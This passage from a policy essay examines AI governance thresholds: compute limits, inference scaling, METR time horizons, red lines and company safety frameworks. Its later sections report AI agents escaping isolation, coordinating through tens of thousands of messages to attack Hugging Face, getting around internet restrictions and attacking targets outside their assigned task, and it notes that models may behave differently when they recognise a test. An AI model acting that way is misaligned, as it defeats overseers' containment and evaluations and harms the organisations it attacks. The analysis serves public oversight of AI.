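An ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would soon need far less:

| Years later | FLOP needed, threefold yearly gain | FLOP needed, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
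| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

In the fastest case, the third-year run would need less than half a percent of the original compute.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected in 2024 that fixed thresholds become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary for policymakers, suggests thresholds that change over time. Cohere trains models itself and has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem Hooker describes is real.

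A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep building larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold, while one who wants to track a fixed level of ability should lower it.

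Alexander Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission that shares its main title with the 2024 paper. They would use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would also raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would have to roughly double at each review to keep pace.

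The EU has moved more slowly than that. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

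Climate policy had a similar problem with CO2 concentrations, and governments kept the 2°C limit while scientists revised the matching concentration. For AI, governments could likewise agree on a dangerous ability as the limit and let a technical body adjust the matching compute figure. But that figure might have to fall by a factor of 9 to 36 in two years, and each revision would affect companies that had already planned training runs.

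The drift weakens a ban more than a filter. If the EU's threshold misses a capable model, the Commission can still classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds. A treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP has no other way to cover a model its threshold misses, unless its drafters add one.

### Computation after training

A developer can also make a model more capable without further training by using more compute for inference (running the finished model), so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times. An attacker with enough computing power to make many attempts might need only one to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

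*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU threshold and the revoked US one don't count inference compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ if its users compensate with enough inference, though the paper presents this as a possibility, not a measured result. Developers can also get around a threshold through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

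*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include inference. Inference would be hard to include in a limit on models, because the amount depends on the user and can vary by task.

Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how people run the models. He rates 20 such controls and finds that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government determined to evade them, so they suit domestic regulation better than a treaty between rivals.

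### Yardsticks that run out

Training compute is at least easy to measure. A common approximation is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Inspectors can also estimate the figure separately from the number of chips and how long they ran. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more generally that independent auditors can check limits on AI development.

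Ability is much harder to measure. The best-known general measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long human experts take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

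METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, leaves out models above 16 hours for this reason, although a limit would most need to cover those models.

Estimates below 16 hours are uncertain too. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) said the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent results by up to 20%.

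METR's data since 2024 imply that time horizons double about every three months, so a factor-of-two error in measuring them would move the date on which a model crosses a threshold by only about three months either way. By comparison, the uncertainty in current warming moves the date on which warming reaches 1.5°C by many years. But governments would also have far less time to respond to the AI threshold.

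METR can add harder tasks. Its January update expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But within months, the best models were near the limit of what the new set could measure. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), extending the scale beyond tasks of about 30 hours is unlikely to be easy, and human time may not be the best measure of difficulty.

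A limit can use a specific test instead of a general yardstick. Anterola and colleagues' proposed threshold depends on one simulated cyberattack, which a model either completes or does not. Such a test can still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the test transcript as more test-like in 83% of random pairs containing one of each, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may be better at this.

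A model may perform worse when it recognizes a test, whereas measuring air temperature does not lower it. Regulators can partly allow for this by treating a test result as the minimum the model can do, since a model that fails to complete an attack in a test may still be capable of it. That is a reason to set a threshold well below the dangerous level, much as the UN's experts recommended a buffer below 2°C.

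### Red lines without a line

Critics of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* objected that it contained no specific red lines. They argued that its definition of a red line could fit almost any AI regulation, so signatories might have expected very different rules. They also found the examples in its accompanying questions and answers too vague. One example was a ban on systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, which existing models arguably already did.

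An organiser replied that the omission was deliberate. Even the core team disagreed about the wording, and the call's prominent signatories might not have signed if it had included a list. The organiser expected governments to negotiate the lines and a technical body to define and update them. The exact threshold might be arbitrary, as it is in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators could have set the acceptable chance of disaster ten times higher or lower.

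This is close to the Jaegers' defence of 2°C, but they were defending a number governments had already recognised. The call is more like the 1992 climate convention, which prohibited "dangerous" interference without defining it. Governments took another 18 years to adopt a temperature limit, whereas the call's organisers allowed 15 months.

The French government announced a joint text on AI security on 9 November 2026. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers promised ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Ten days later, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

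### Thresholds that companies crossed or rewrote

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a free-rider problem, because a company that stops alone loses business while its rivals continue to create the risk.

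OpenAI left its threshold in place but went on to cross it. Its framework required it to stop developing any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not being done under stricter controls. It declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

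The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. These restrictions were a response to the threshold, which is meant to trigger safeguards when a model crosses it, so the threshold did not simply fail.

But OpenAI also decided for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The filters may prevent much of this in normal use, but the result shows that safety depends heavily on them.

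Overshooting a climate limit is harder to reverse than overshooting an AI limit, because a developer can withdraw access to a model within hours, while lowering the global temperature by a tenth of a degree could take decades. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or a rival releases a similar one without restrictions. A company's own threshold is easier to abandon than the 1.5°C limit, which no single government can remove from the Paris Agreement.

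In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he wanted outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. She notes that much of this had been EU law since August 2025. A company cannot rewrite EU rules by itself, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

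### The Hugging Face attack as a focusing event

The case for numerical limits assumes that AI may never produce a shock clear enough to force a response, but events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on this. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

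The attack meets most of Birkland's criteria. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and most officials and voters probably learned of it at about the same time. It is unclear whether it also crossed the Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks, because the scientists' statement did not specify how much harm counts as serious.

It also led OpenAI to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. After another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a much broader pause, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, suspended external cyber evaluations. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting,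 where they apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that it does not require companies to report to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. No federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities either, so the United States may have little information to share through the AI safety channel with China.

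None of these measures, as reported, includes a numerical limit on AI. One reason may be that the shock drew attention to its immediate causes. The agents had escaped from a test, so better isolation, auditing and incident reporting were obvious remedies. A limit on training compute would not have helped anyone work out how to contain the agents or when OpenAI should resume training. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Outsiders could have checked that decision against an agreed maximum rate of escapes in independent tests.

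It may be too early to judge the political effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened only four months ago. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, though it already had oil-spill legislation to work from in 1989. The federal AI bills that Lee and Hedlin describe as stalled include one on incident reporting, which Congress could pass without deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable.
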